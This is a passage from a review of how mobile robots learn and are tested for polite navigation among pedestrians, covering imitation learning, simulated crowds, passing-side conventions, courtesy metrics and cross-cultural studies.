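A label for the passing side is more useful than a city's name, because a builder can measure which side people pass on in a new place, but a policy can't use the name of a city it wasn't trained on. City names can also stand for other differences, such as the type of robot. Marpally and colleagues list policies that take account of culture and robot type as future work, so there are no results yet for such labels on ACME. MuSoHu's "casual" and "rush" labels could be used in a similar way for assertiveness.

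### Which parts of the training method matter

A robot can also behave badly because of how engineers trained it. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) kept the demonstrations the same and changed the training. They had recorded 11 hours on a crowded university campus, where a Jackal robot followed a set route by itself and an operator took over when necessary. In 73% of the data, the robot was following its route, so most examples contain no decision by the operator.

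In simulation, plain behaviour cloning succeeded in 27.8% of runs and the improved method in 98.1%. The table gives the results of 24 real runs, in which the robot met four to six people at a time.

| Who controlled the robot | Successful runs | Collisions per metre | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 38% | 0.06 | 23.3 s |
| Improved method | 79% | 0.01 | 28.2 s |
| The operator who had made the recordings | – | – | 25.2 s |

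Plain cloning was fastest largely because it often drove into people, who then had to get out of its way. The improved method still collided about once every 100 metres, though often only by clipping someone during a turn.

Three changes helped most. The first was to train with AdamW, an algorithm that keeps the network's weights small. The second was to move the weights part of the way towards random values at regular intervals. The third was to add a mirror image of every example, which doubles the data without further recording.

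Mirroring also removes the recording site's habit of passing on one side, because every pass on the right is copied as a pass on the left. Han and colleagues suggest going further and designing the network to treat mirror images alike. Such a network could not learn to keep right from people's positions alone. A builder who wants both the extra data and the local habit can add the passing side as an input and switch it from "keep right" to "keep left" in the mirrored copy.

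The improved method has a multi-modal output covering 27 sequences of left, straight or right over the next three steps, each with its own probability and exact speeds. A version without these options, trained only on squared error, still succeeded in 93.5% of simulated runs, although the averaging problem should be severe when mirrored data is an even mix of left and right. Probably few encounters were exactly symmetrical, and the simulated people did part of the avoiding. Han and colleagues also chose not to measure distance from people, so a robot that waited for people to move aside first could still have scored well.

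### ViNT and NoMaD on unfamiliar recordings

ViNT and NoMaD are general navigation models that steer by camera images and are meant to work on new robots in new places with little or no extra training. Marpally and colleagues compared the paths the models generated with those the demonstrators took. The table gives the average final displacement error.

| Model | SCAND | MuSoHu | ACME |
|---|---|---|---|
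| ViNT | 0.46 m | 0.83 m | 0.85 m |
| NoMaD | 0.79 m | 1.53 m | 1.44 m |

ViNT and NoMaD should not be compared with each other, because the published angle errors imply that ViNT's paths have five points and NoMaD's have eight.

Both models were trained on SCAND, and their errors were almost twice as large on ACME, which was recorded outside the United States. The errors were about as large on MuSoHu as on ACME, even though MuSoHu, like SCAND, comes from the United States. The larger errors therefore seem to be due more to unfamiliar data than to foreign pedestrians. ACME's scenes are also harder. A conventional planner failed about twice as often per minute on ACME as on SCAND, mainly because somebody was standing at the point it was trying to reach.

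The errors are an even worse measure of courtesy. Suppose a demonstrator moves 0.6 metres to the right to pass someone. A model that moves 0.6 metres to the left has an error of 1.2 metres, while one that heads straight for the person has an error of 0.6 metres. Where people have no preferred side, the model with the larger error is more polite. A more useful comparison would count, at each site, how often each model passed on the side people there prefer and how often it slowed down when the demonstrator did.

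In *HUMAIN*, Song, Le and colleagues (2026) found that ViNT, NoMaD and a similar model, GNM, tended to continue straight ahead whatever the situation, often without accounting for people. Averaging may be one cause, and another may be that most recorded driving is straight. Song and colleagues trained their own model on SCAND, leaving out scenes with nobody nearby or hardly any turning. On about 2,000 examples from a different robot, its predicted path was on average 0.58 metres from the driver's, compared with 0.75 metres for GNM, the best of the other three.

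HUMAIN first trains a large "teacher" network on camera images and people's joint positions, then trains a small "student" network to match it from the images alone. Body posture seems to have contributed little, since the error was only 7 millimetres larger when the teacher had no joint positions. HUMAIN also had an advantage over the other three models, because it received the coordinates of its goal while they received a picture of it.

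On a real robot, HUMAIN steered left when someone approached diagonally from the right, and right when they came from the left. This is a sensible way to yield, but it does not show which side the robot would pass on in a head-on meeting. Song and colleagues say the model is not yet reliable enough for general use, and they warn that SCAND may reflect its operators' preferences.

### Learning from city-walking videos

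Online videos offer far more demonstrators than a laboratory could recruit. *UrbanNav* (2025) uses city-walking videos to train a model that follows instructions in ordinary language, and reports that the model generalises well and copes with busy streets. *Stereo4DWalker* (2025) uses stereo videos, whose two viewpoints help recover distances. Cai and colleagues describe a related system, LeLaN, in which a vision-language model adds instructions to first-person videos and a faster model learns from the annotated videos.

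The bystanders in these videos make way for a person, not a robot. When clips aren't labeled by city, street scenes can partly replace the label because a model could learn to associate parked cars or road signs with the local passing side, but hospital corridors have few such clues.

A builder can test whether a model has a habit of passing people on one side by showing it a person approaching head-on in a plain corridor, then the mirror image. A model that has learned to keep right will go right both times. If it switches sides when the image is flipped, it is reacting to something in the picture, such as a door or the exact position of the other person.

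## Learning in simulated crowds

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than imitation, and much of that practice goes wrong. In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation for 100 million steps of a tenth of a second each. This took 26 hours on one graphics card. The same training among real people would take about 116 days of non-stop driving and involve collisions, because the robot learns what to avoid partly by running into it.

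Simulated walkers then replace the recording site, and the robot learns to do whatever their programmed reactions allow. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, compared over 100 works on deep reinforcement learning for this task. They report that the most popular simulator, CrowdNav, moves its people by the social force model or by a rule called ORCA instead of using recorded human motion. Several older simulators also give every walker the same parameters, according to *GROVE* (2026). Such a crowd does not include both hurried commuters and people with walking frames.

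### ORCA, or half the avoiding each

ORCA stands for optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. At each step, the program checks whether two walkers would collide within a set time if they kept their present velocities. If so, it finds u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent the collision. As *PORCA* (2018) sets out the rule, each walker must make at least half of that change. The walker then takes the permitted velocity closest to the one it wanted. Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2024), in *AVOCADO*, write the split more generally:

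walker's part = α × u, robot's part = (1 − α) × u

Here α is the walker's share of the avoiding, from 0 to 1, and ORCA sets it at 0.5.

*NH-TTC* (2019) explains why sharing the avoidance helps. If each party makes the whole change needed to avoid a collision, both find the way clear, turn back towards their goals and are on a collision course again, so they oscillate. The one-half share comes from the symmetry between two identical machines, not from measurements of pedestrians. In the Ann Arbor experiment, people did essentially none of the avoiding.

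Suppose a robot and a walker meet head-on and need 0.6 metres between their centres to pass. The reward function subtracts a little for each detour and a lot for a collision, so the robot learns the smallest sidestep that avoids collisions with its training partners. The table shows what happens if the robot keeps to that sidestep when it later meets people who contribute a different share of the 0.6 metres.

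| Share taken by walkers in training | Sidestep the robot learns | Meets someone who takes none | Meets someone who takes half | Meets someone who takes all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 m | Just clears | 0.3 m to spare | 0.6 m to spare |
| Half | 0.3 m | 0.3 m short | Just clears | 0.3 m to spare |
| All | 0 | 0.6 m short | 0.3 m short | Just clears |

If a robot and a pedestrian leave too little room to pass, one of them has to move aside at the last moment to avoid contact. The robot trained among pedestrians who didn't make way is the most considerate of the three, but it may freeze in a dense crowd because its training didn't include people letting it through.

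In practice, ORCA walkers can be more accommodating than the table suggests, because they recalculate at every step. If the robot holds its course, a walker makes half of the necessary change, then half of what remains, and after four steps has made 94% of it. *NH-TTC* uses a similar half-step and reports that it still reaches a collision-free course within a few steps when the other party does nothing. A robot rewarded for speed can therefore learn to be assertive, because ORCA walkers will do nearly all the avoiding if it does none, even though their rule is meant to divide the avoiding equally.

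### Walkers who ignore the robot

A designer can remove that incentive by making the robot invisible to the walkers, who then avoid only each other. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested several planners this way, in simulated groups of 10 to 25. They varied the proportion of cooperative robots from 1% to 100% and ran 128 random scenarios for each combination.

Planners did badly when they were built on the wrong assumption about whether others would cooperate. ORCA assumes that others will help avoid collisions, and it collided with blind walkers in both illustrated scenes. RVO-RL, a learned planner tuned for full cooperation, did best when everyone cooperated and succeeded less often as blind walkers replaced cooperative robots. SARL, a learned planner meant for crowds that don't cooperate, got through the blind walkers in those scenes. When other robots were also avoiding it, its path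 became irregular, probably because of the reciprocal dance, and it sometimes collided.

AVOCADO, their own planner, estimates α for each person during the approach from changes in that person's velocity. In simulated head-on meetings, a robot that initially assumed a lot of help hit a blind walker before it could correct its estimate, and one that assumed almost no help collided with a cooperative robot. A robot that started at one half avoided both collisions, so one half is a reasonable first guess even where it would be a poor fixed rule.

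The planner also ran on real robots in 33 trials with 19 pedestrians, who had no instructions on how to treat the robots. In one trial, the pedestrians did not give way and the robots did all the avoiding. In another, a pedestrian stepped aside, and the robot detected this and went straight on. That is efficient, but a robot that does less whenever the other person does more leaves the avoiding to considerate or nervous people. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues judge the planner by collisions and travel time, which do not measure this imbalance. A builder could cap the estimate of α at 0.5, so that the robot always does at least half of the avoiding.

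### SA-CADRL, a convention written into the reward

ORCA has no bias toward passing on the left or the right. Chen and colleagues wanted a bias, and their system, SA-CADRL, is the clearest example of designers building a passing convention into training. Its simulated walkers are copies of the robot, all steered by the same network, so the whole crowd learns the convention together.

The robot earns a reward for reaching its goal, which shrinks the later it arrives, and a penalty for colliding or coming within 0.2 metres of another walker. From these, the network learns to estimate how good each situation is, and the robot picks the velocity that leads to the best one. Chen and colleagues then subtract a small extra penalty whenever the nearest walker is in the wrong place. For the right-handed convention, the penalty applies in these cases:

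| Manoeuvre | Where the other walker is | How the other walker is moving |
|---|---|---|
| Passing | 1 to 4 m ahead and up to 2 m to the right | Within 45° of the opposite direction |
| Overtaking | Up to 3 m ahead and up to 1 m to the left | More slowly, within 45° of the same direction |
| Crossing | Less than 2 m away | From left to right, with a further condition on relative velocity |

These zones only lead the robot to prefer one of two equally quick ways round, so they need not be exact. With the original zones, training settled within 700 episodes. With zones 30% smaller, it took 1,250 episodes and led to much the same behaviour. Larger zones could make training unstable.

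The training runs as follows:

1. The program fits the network to a set of example paths.
2. It creates random encounters between two to four walkers and lets the current network steer them all, with occasional random moves.
3. It mirrors some of the resulting paths, so that a pass on the left becomes a pass on the right.
4. It stores the paths, keeping those that ended in collisions separate. At least 90% of encounters are easy, and the hard ones would otherwise get lost among them.
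5. It updates the network from a sample of both stores and repeats.

Without the mirroring, the robot could still keep to the wrong side after 2,000 episodes, because random moves rarely switch a whole pass from one side to the other. Training for 3,000 episodes took about nine hours.

Chen and colleagues tested the results on 200 random encounters, balanced by mirror images. The table gives the percentage that followed the right-handed convention when two walkers met, and the average time lost compared with walking straight to the goal.

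| Method | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 55% | 49% | 50% | 0.46 s |
| CADRL, the earlier learner | 63% | 62% | 57% | 0.25 s |
| SA-CADRL, no side penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| SA-CADRL, left-handed penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| SA-CADRL, right-handed penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

ORCA splits nearly evenly between the left- and right-handed conventions, and CADRL splits about 40 to 60. With the penalty, the split is about 85 to 15 in the chosen direction for crossing and overtaking, and 98 to 2 for passing. The robot still breaks the convention when keeping it would take too long, and the size of the penalty determines how much delay it accepts. Chen and colleagues report that following the convention increases lost time by about 20%, which here is only about 0.05 seconds. The robot follows the convention less consistently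 among four walkers, where the right-handed version kept to it in 88% of passes, 71% of crossings and 70% of overtakings.

The score favours the robot because a path counts as a violation when another walker stays for more than half a second in one of the penalty zones the robot was trained to keep clear. Passing on the correct side also does not guarantee a comfortable distance. The closest gap between walkers averaged about 0.2 metres, though on the real vehicle Chen and colleagues added a comfort buffer to each pedestrian's estimated size.

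Without the side penalty, the robot mostly passed on the right and also overtook on the right, a mixture of the two human conventions. With CADRL, two identical walkers passed each other on the right, but two of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. Chen and colleagues attribute such habits largely to the network's starting values and the random encounters in its training. Builders should therefore check which side a robot passes on, even if nobody intended it to prefer one.

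A real vehicle running the right-handed version made ten trips through a campus building at 1.2 metres per second, with about ten people a minute coming within 2 metres. The safety driver never intervened. Chen and colleagues say the vehicle generally kept to the convention, but they give no counts. People there also keep right, which would have helped. They did not test the left-handed version among real pedestrians.

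### What has changed since 2017

The networks have improved more than the methods for measuring courtesy. Newer designs can process many people at once and keep track of how they moved. Yet Kabir and Mysorewala found that 65% of the works they surveyed report success rate and 57% report collision rate, while measures such as yielding or queuing appear only once or twice. About half the works included tests on a physical robot. Kabir and Mysorewala also warn that policies tend to do well in one type of crowd and fail in unfamiliar ones, including crowds with different cultural habits.

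*RANGER* (Pang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) still relies on ORCA and hand-written manners, but combines them with human driving. Its camera-guided robot first copied 94 kilometres of simulated driving from 50 scenes, in which ORCA guided the pedestrians. ORCA also drove the robot in six of every ten runs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning drove it in three and a person in one, so only a tenth of the runs contain a person's judgement of when to wait.

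In one simulated crossing after this stage, the robot went first while the walker gave way, and the run counted as a success. A crowd in which pedestrians help avoid collisions could well teach a robot to go first, though a single case can't establish the cause.

The second stage used reinforcement learning to teach four skills: avoiding people, yielding, merging into a stream of walkers and passing around groups. For yielding, Pang and colleagues scripted when the robot should wait and when it should set off again. They penalised movement during the wait, a wrong speed afterwards and any sideways movement, so yielding here means slowing down on a straight line. All four skills also share a penalty for closeness, which is at its maximum below 0.45 metres and otherwise starts from

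(1.2 − d) / (1.2 − 0.45)

where d is the closest distance in metres. At 0.9 metres this gives 0.4, which the program then reduces if the encounter is still some seconds away. Beyond 1.2 metres there is no penalty. As with SACSoN's 0.45 metres, a builder who wants a different distance has to retrain.

After this stage, the robot slowed down in the same crossing and let the walker go first. Across 600 runs in simulated buildings it had not trained in, the success rate rose from 57.5% to 63.3%, and the share of runs with a pedestrian collision fell from 25% to 14.7%. That collision rate is still far too high for a hospital, although the test was designed to produce frequent encounters.

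The written rewards seem to explain much of the yielding. With the same rewards, an existing training method called Flow-GRPO slowed the robot by 0.46 metres per second at crossings, almost as much as RANGER's 0.47, though RANGER left more room (1.40 metres against 1.13). A third method with the same rewards slowed the robot by only 0.11 metres per second, so the training method matters too. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their walkers did not fully react to the robot in the second stage, and that designers chose that stage's objectives instead of deriving them from human behaviour.

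### Walkers taken from recordings

Simulators can also base their walkers on recordings of real people. Wang and colleagues turned 33.8 hours of city-walking videos into training scenes, in which people repeat their recorded movements whatever the robot does. They trained other versions of the robot with walkers who react, controlled by either a social force model or Trajectron++, a learned motion predictor. They tested every version with all three kinds of walker. The robot trained on replayed people did best overall and coped with walkers who reacted. This fits the sidestep example, where a robot that expects no help from people can still manage when they give some.

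In 2,155 test scenes from cities absent from the training videos, the robot reached its goal 92.6% of the time and hit a pedestrian 3.7% of the time. Trips averaged 12.2 seconds, including 0.24 seconds within 1.2 metres of anyone. The 0.24-second figure is probably too low, because the cameras faced forwards and people who leave the picture soon vanish from the simulation, often just as they come alongside. In a separate simulator with reactive crowds, the same robot succeeded in 81.2% of runs, against 75.0% for the best competing method. It also succeeded in 19 of 20 physical trials.

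None of this shows much about courtesy, because the reward's only term for it is a penalty for collisions. The replayed people had also already made way for the person with the camera, and the robot starts within 2 metres of that person's route. If it stays on the route, people appear to step aside for it, while elsewhere they walk straight through it. The training videos come from 12 cities, but the robot isn't told which city it is in or the side on which people pass there, so it has the same difficulty as the unlabelled policies that learn from mixed demonstrations.

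*GROVE* also objects that replayed people cannot react to the robot. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) offers a compromise. A model trained on real paths generates new ones towards any goal the user sets, and a second model makes the simulated bodies follow them with movements learned from recorded human motion. Because these walkers are themselves trained on recordings, a builder has to trace where those recordings were made, as with any other data. RANGER builds on this simulator but guides its walkers with ORCA.

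To train a robot for a particular corridor, a developer could fit the simulated pedestrians to paths recorded there, then vary how much each one does to avoid the robot. Some should ignore it completely, as a blind visitor or someone looking at a phone will. The rest could do as much of the avoiding as people in that corridor do when they meet a robot, which requires recordings with a robot present.

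## Testing whether a robot is polite, and to whom

A robot's high success rate in simulation is poor evidence that it is polite. Tests of courtesy range from running a formula over recorded paths to watching a walkway for weeks. Every test relies on somebody's idea of courtesy, which usually comes from a particular place.

### Gaps, delays and detours

Geometric measures take the least effort because they need only the tracks of the robot and the people near it. Common ones are the smallest gap between the robot and a person, the time the robot spends close to somebody, the delay it causes and how far people stray from their path. Stratton and colleagues, for example, measured path irregularity, or how much people turn away from their goal per metre walked.

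Wenzel and Probst compared such measures with their Responsibility score by simulating a robot and a person who start 20 metres apart and swap places.

| Measure | Only the person steps aside | Only the robot steps aside | Both step aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's average speed | 1.0 m/s | 0.98 m/s | 0.99 m/s |
| Gap as they pass | 1.18 m | 1.18 m | 1.54 m |
| Shortest time to collision | 3.63 s | 3.63 s | 4.79 s |
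| Conflict Intensity | 4.91 | 4.91 | 3.89 |
| Robot's Responsibility | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The pushy robot leaves the same gap as the considerate one and drives slightly faster, which usually counts in a robot's favour. Conflict Intensity, a second measure that Wenzel and Probst propose, adds up over time how directly the robot and the pedestrian are heading for each other. It improves when either of them moves early. Only Responsibility distinguishes the first two columns. No people rated these simulated meetings, so the results show that the usual measures can miss rudeness, but not how often.

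A robot can keep a larger distance from people by behaving in a way that obstructs them. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran eight controllers through eight situations, five times each, in a laboratory in Turin. In one situation, the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as somebody came out. The two controllers that kept the largest distances, 0.83 and 0.60 metres, got the lowest overall ratings, 2.38 and 2.44 out of 5. These two controllers each reached the goal in only one run out of five, and the one that kept 0.83 metres tended to stop in the corner just as the person appeared. The best-rated controller scored 3.85 and kept 0.50 metres. Five runs per controller are too few for a firm ranking, but the pattern matches that of a robot that waits politely in a doorway and blocks it.

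*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven measures with the opinions of 70 people who watched animations of 24 real runs. Distance to the nearest person, time spent very close to people, time to the goal and the robot's speed each correlated with at least one of the viewers' four ratings, but path length did not. No measure captured smoothness well. A program also sorted the runs into two groups, once by the measures and once by the ratings. When it used all eleven measures, the two groupings agreed no better than chance. The best subset raised agreement to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it was the best of 2,047 subsets on the same 24 runs, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

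How people normally move at a site affects geometric measures. Museum visitors wander even when no robot is present, so testers should record the same walkway with and without the robot and compare. If people take an average of 16.0 seconds to cross a hall without the robot and 16.6 seconds with it, the average delay is 0.6 seconds. The average would be the same if one person in ten lost 6 seconds and the rest lost none, so the results should include the longest delays too.

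### Likeness to a demonstration

Another test compares the robot's planned path with the path a human driver took in the same situation. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, used the SCAND recordings from Austin this way. They gave each planner a goal 10 metres ahead on the driver's path and measured the Hausdorff distance between the two paths:

d = the larger of (the greatest distance from any point on the driver's path to the nearest point on the robot's path) and (the same with the paths swapped)

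They counted a plan as socially compliant if d was below a small threshold, and mainly discuss the results for 1.0 metre.

Like the displacement errors of ViNT and NoMaD, this distance penalises a courteous pass on the other side more than a collision course. If the driver moved 0.6 metres to the right, a robot that moves 0.6 metres to the left scores about 1.2 metres and fails, while one that heads straight for the person scores 0.6 metres and passes. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold that accepts the pass on the left also accepts the collision course. The test would therefore fail a robot for following local manners in a place where people keep left.

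The Hausdorff distance also ignores time. If the driver waited for somebody to cross and then drove on, a robot that follows the same path but cuts in front of that person has a distance of zero.

Raj and colleagues tested four planners with their default settings. A standard planner called move_base, the only one without courtesy terms, matched the drivers best, in over 80% of situations. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reports the same comparison, in which adding a layer that keeps the robot away from people lowered the figure to 60%. The Austin drivers may have left less room than that layer requires, or most situations may have needed no avoiding, in which case a planner could score well mainly by driving straight.

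People's ratings were less favourable to move_base. In head-on meetings with the wheeled Jackal robot, it scored 2.66, while a hybrid that switched to a learned planner in difficult situations scored 4.04. With the four-legged Spot, move_base scored 3.73 and the hybrid 3.70. Comparing paths alone cannot show this difference between robots.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the driver's behaviour may not be the only compliant one. Human behaviour may not be the right standard for a robot either. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) found that people were more lenient when a robot broke a social norm than when a person did.

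### Scores learned from ratings

A learned metric is a model that predicts the score people would give a robot. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) built one called SN26 in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. They collected 4,427 robot trajectories, of which 4,245 were simulated. Of the 182 real ones, 109 came from one laboratory at Aston University in England and 73 from the SACSoN recordings. They changed the walls in these scenes to produce 7,472 versions. Raters watched overhead videos, each with a short description of the robot's task, and scored the robot on a slider from 0 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good).

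SN26 receives the robot's position, speed and acceleration, its distances to people and objects, any collisions, and how many people are within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres. A language model also turns the task description into ten numbers, such as how urgent the task is and how much distance the robot should keep. SN26 has no input for the country, the side on which people there pass each other, or whether a person is a child or uses a wheelchair.

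On 211 test trajectories, SN26's predictions differed from the raters' scores by 0.16 on average. Their correlation with those scores was 0.80, while none of the hand-made measures had a correlation stronger than 0.42, positive or negative. The comparison favours SN26, because it combines many of those measures and was trained on scores from the same raters. A fairer comparison would use a weighted sum of the hand-made measures, fitted to the same scores. Removing the inputs for urgency and preferred speed raised SN26's error only from 0.160 to 0.162, while removing the collision inputs raised it to 0.190, so SN26 depends much more on the collision inputs.

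The main limitation is the number and choice of raters. Forty-nine people gave 6,481 ratings, but Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept only the 4,402 ratings from 22 of those people. They first dropped 15 people who had not answered all the control questions, then others whose answers were inconsistent or too far from the group's average. The second step removes careless raters, but it can also remove someone with different standards of politeness, such as a group's only wheelchair user.

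The dataset records each rater's country of residence, but Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues report no comparison between countries. They split the data by trajectory, not by rater, so the test does not show how well SN26 predicts the opinions of new people. They also trained SN26 on mirrored copies of the trajectories, each with its original score, which makes it less likely to learn a preference for left or right.

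*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts whether a robot seems competent. Sixty people in virtual reality followed a guide robot through a warehouse and rated it at random intervals, giving 2,964 eight-second samples. The researchers drew a diagram of which factors influence which others and estimated the probabilities from the data. For people left out of the training, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the best earlier model.

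When the model predicts a low rating, the method searches for a small change in the robot's movement that should raise the rating. Eighty people in North America rated videos of the original and changed movements. Where the model had correctly predicted low competence, the average competence rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5. Where it had wrongly predicted low competence, the average still rose, from 2.69 to 3.42.

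A robot could be rated more competent without being more polite, though. The model leaves out walls and bystanders and tends to send the robot straight towards its goal, which could mean pushing through a crowd. Everyone else in the changed videos moved exactly as before, so raters could not see anyone jump aside.

### Asking people who have met the robot

Questionnaires after real encounters can capture annoyance and fear, which tracks and videos may miss. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Woven City, a Toyota development in Japan. The robot moves from the middle of the corridor to the left when an oncoming person is 8 metres away. The 42 participants also met versions that swerved, slowed or stopped only at close range. The robot travels at 0.4 metres per second. If the person walks at 1.3 metres per second, a reaction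 at 8 metres gives them 4.7 seconds to see what the robot is doing, while a reaction at 1.2 metres gives them 0.7 seconds.

Participants rated the early move significantly better for safety, smoothness and politeness in the straight corridor. At blind corners, no version was clearly better. The study is good evidence for making room early. The robot moved left because that is the norm in Japan, but no version moved early to the right, so the study is not good evidence for choosing the local side.

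People who meet a robot in person can also give the opposite judgment from people who watch one on video. Shiba and colleagues cite an online video survey in which viewers rated a robot that stopped as the most polite. In their own pilot study, ten people met the robot in a corridor and generally rated stopping lowest. The two studies used different robots and corridors, so video may not be the only cause of the difference.

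The wording of a questionnaire can also reflect local customs. In the 320-run laboratory test, Trepella and colleagues defined friendliness as following social norms, such as keeping to the right in corridors. The person in their head-on scenario also kept right, and all 30 raters were Italians aged 20 to 40. A robot that kept left would have broken the stated rule even if nobody minded. Using the same questionnaire in Osaka would penalise robots for keeping left, as people there do.

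### Watching a walkway

Field observation takes the most time, but it shows how people behave when they have not agreed to be in an experiment and have somewhere to go. Observers can count how many people slow down, step off the pavement or turn back when the robot comes. They cannot see irritation that people hide, or people who now take another route to avoid the robot. Reactions may also change as regular passers-by get used to the robot, so the first week and the third month need separate counts.

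Observation is inefficient for learning about small groups. If one passer-by in 200 uses a wheelchair, observers must watch about 12,000 people to see 60 wheelchair users. The results also apply most directly to the walkway observed, so they are more useful to its owner than to anyone else.

### Showing similar robots to people of different countries

Cross-country experiments have mostly studied where a robot should stop to talk. In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) asked 12 Arab and 12 German participants to imagine a conversation with two robots, each 56 centimetres tall. Participants placed one robot and then themselves. On average, the Arab group stood 66 centimetres from the robots and the German group stood 86. Because the groups were small, a simple comparison of the averages gives a wide 95% interval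 for the difference, from roughly 0 to 40 centimetres. Both groups left about 40 centimetres between the two robots when arranging them to talk only to each other.

In a second study with mostly the same people, the robots walked up and stopped 65 or 85 centimetres away. Each group's preferences split evenly between the two distances. However, half of the people did not notice the difference, and the robots' gibberish speech unsettled some participants. Among those who did notice, five of six Arab participants preferred the closer distance and four of seven Germans the larger one. Anxiety about robots had a clearer influence. In both groups, people who preferred the larger distance had been more anxious beforehand.

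*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014) reports an online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. All three groups preferred a robot that stayed out of people's intimate space. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did, while Argentinian ratings were more like the American ones. The Argentinian result is surprising because Argentinians preferred the shortest distance to an acquaintance in the 42-country survey by Sorokowska and colleagues. They preferred about 60 centimetres, half the Hungarian figure, as Sicorello, Stevanov and colleagues (2019) point out. National averages for conversation between people are therefore a doubtful guide even to how robots should approach people.

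None of these studies had the same robot pass people in corridors in two countries. The Ann Arbor and Toulouse experiment came closer, but it used different robots.

### Rating habits and real preferences

People in two countries may give different ratings because they want different things or use the scale differently. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan the same picture and description of a cleaning robot. On seven-point scales, those in Germany accepted the robot more and felt less threatened than those in Japan.

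However, the Japanese answers varied less than the German ones on 19 of the 21 scales, and many of their averages were closer to the midpoint, 4. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows where the German average would be if the German answers were squeezed towards 4 until they varied as little as the Japanese ones.

| Question | Germany | Japan | Germany, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|
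| Acceptance of the robot | 5.74 | 5.44 | 5.43 |
| Physical threat | 2.52 | 3.27 | 2.80 |
| Emotional threat | 2.38 | 3.19 | 2.64 |

The adjustment removes the whole difference in acceptance but leaves a difference of about half a point in both threat ratings. So the difference in acceptance could be a rating habit, while Japanese participants probably did feel more threatened. The calculation doesn't prove this, because the Japanese participants may have agreed more with one another.

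Some groups may use rating scales more cautiously than others. Testers can reduce this problem by having everyone meet two robots and choose the more considerate one. Suppose one group gives the robots average ratings of 4.6 and 3.0, and another gives them 4.0 and 3.2. If 80% of each group choose the first robot, the second group's smaller gap may come from cautious use of the scale rather than a weaker preference. Testers can also avoid rating scales by measuring distances that people choose for themselves, as in the study by Eresha and colleagues.

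### A test plan that a reviewer could demand

A reviewer should first ask whose opinions a claim of politeness rests on.

| Test | Raters | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues | 22 of 49 people; countries not compared | Videos |
| Diehl and colleagues, online study | 80 North American adults with normal or corrected vision | Videos |
| Trepella and colleagues, 24 runs | 70 people from Italy, Spain and France, aged 20 to 60 | Animations |
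| Trepella and colleagues, 320 runs | 30 Italians, aged 20 to 40 | Real encounters |

Children are missing wherever the ages are known, and blind people cannot judge a video. For a robot that will work in a particular building, a reviewer could demand these steps:

1. Record the walkway without the robot on at least ten days, to learn the usual gaps, walking times and passing side.
2. Set the limits before testing, including the smallest gap, the longest delay and what the delay is measured against.
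3. Compare the robot with a planner that has no courtesy terms and with a copy that passes on the other side. Participants should not know which version they are meeting.
4. Include head-on meetings, overtaking, crossings, doorways and blind corners. Tell participants where to go, but not how to treat the robot.
5. Measure gaps, delays, passing side and Responsibility, then ask participants which version was more considerate and why.
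6. Report every group separately, and show the results both with and without any raters the testers excluded.
7. Repeat the test after a month of use, and again after any change to the robot's software.

Four groups need their own encounters and their own results, because the usual measures can miss what matters to them.

| Group | What to check | How to adapt the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | Whether they had to stop, reverse or leave the smooth part of the path | Measure gaps from the edge of the chair, not from the person's centre |
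| Blind people | Whether the robot gave way without relying on them to notice it, and whether it touched a cane or disturbed a guide dog | Ask questions aloud, and test with the building's normal noise |
| Older people | Whether they had to brake suddenly, and how long they took to get going again | Include people with sticks and walking frames, and report them separately |
| Children | Whether the robot detected them and stopped when they ran up to it | Start with a child-sized dummy, then test with parents present and use simple questions |

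The number of participants determines what the test can show. If the robot blocks none of 20 wheelchair users, the true rate of blocking could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 users and no failures, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Sixty encounters with 20 people are weaker evidence than 60 encounters with 60 different people, because a robot that copes with one person's chair will probably cope with it again.

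The limits must apply to each group separately. A robot that blocks 5 of 10 wheelchair users and 4 of 190 other people has an overall failure rate of 4.5%, so it would pass a 5% limit applied to everyone together.

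## What delivery and service robots have shown in use

Robots in daily use meet many people who never agreed to take part in a test. Starship Technologies, the largest operator of delivery robots, had made 500,000 deliveries by the start of the 2020 academic year and 3 million by February 2022, according to *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (Gehrke, Russo and colleagues, 2022). *Delivery Robots*, by Living Streets, a British campaign group that wants the robots off pavements, puts Starship's total at over 10 million and reports that delivery robots of some kind work in more than 80 cities in North America, Europe and Asia.

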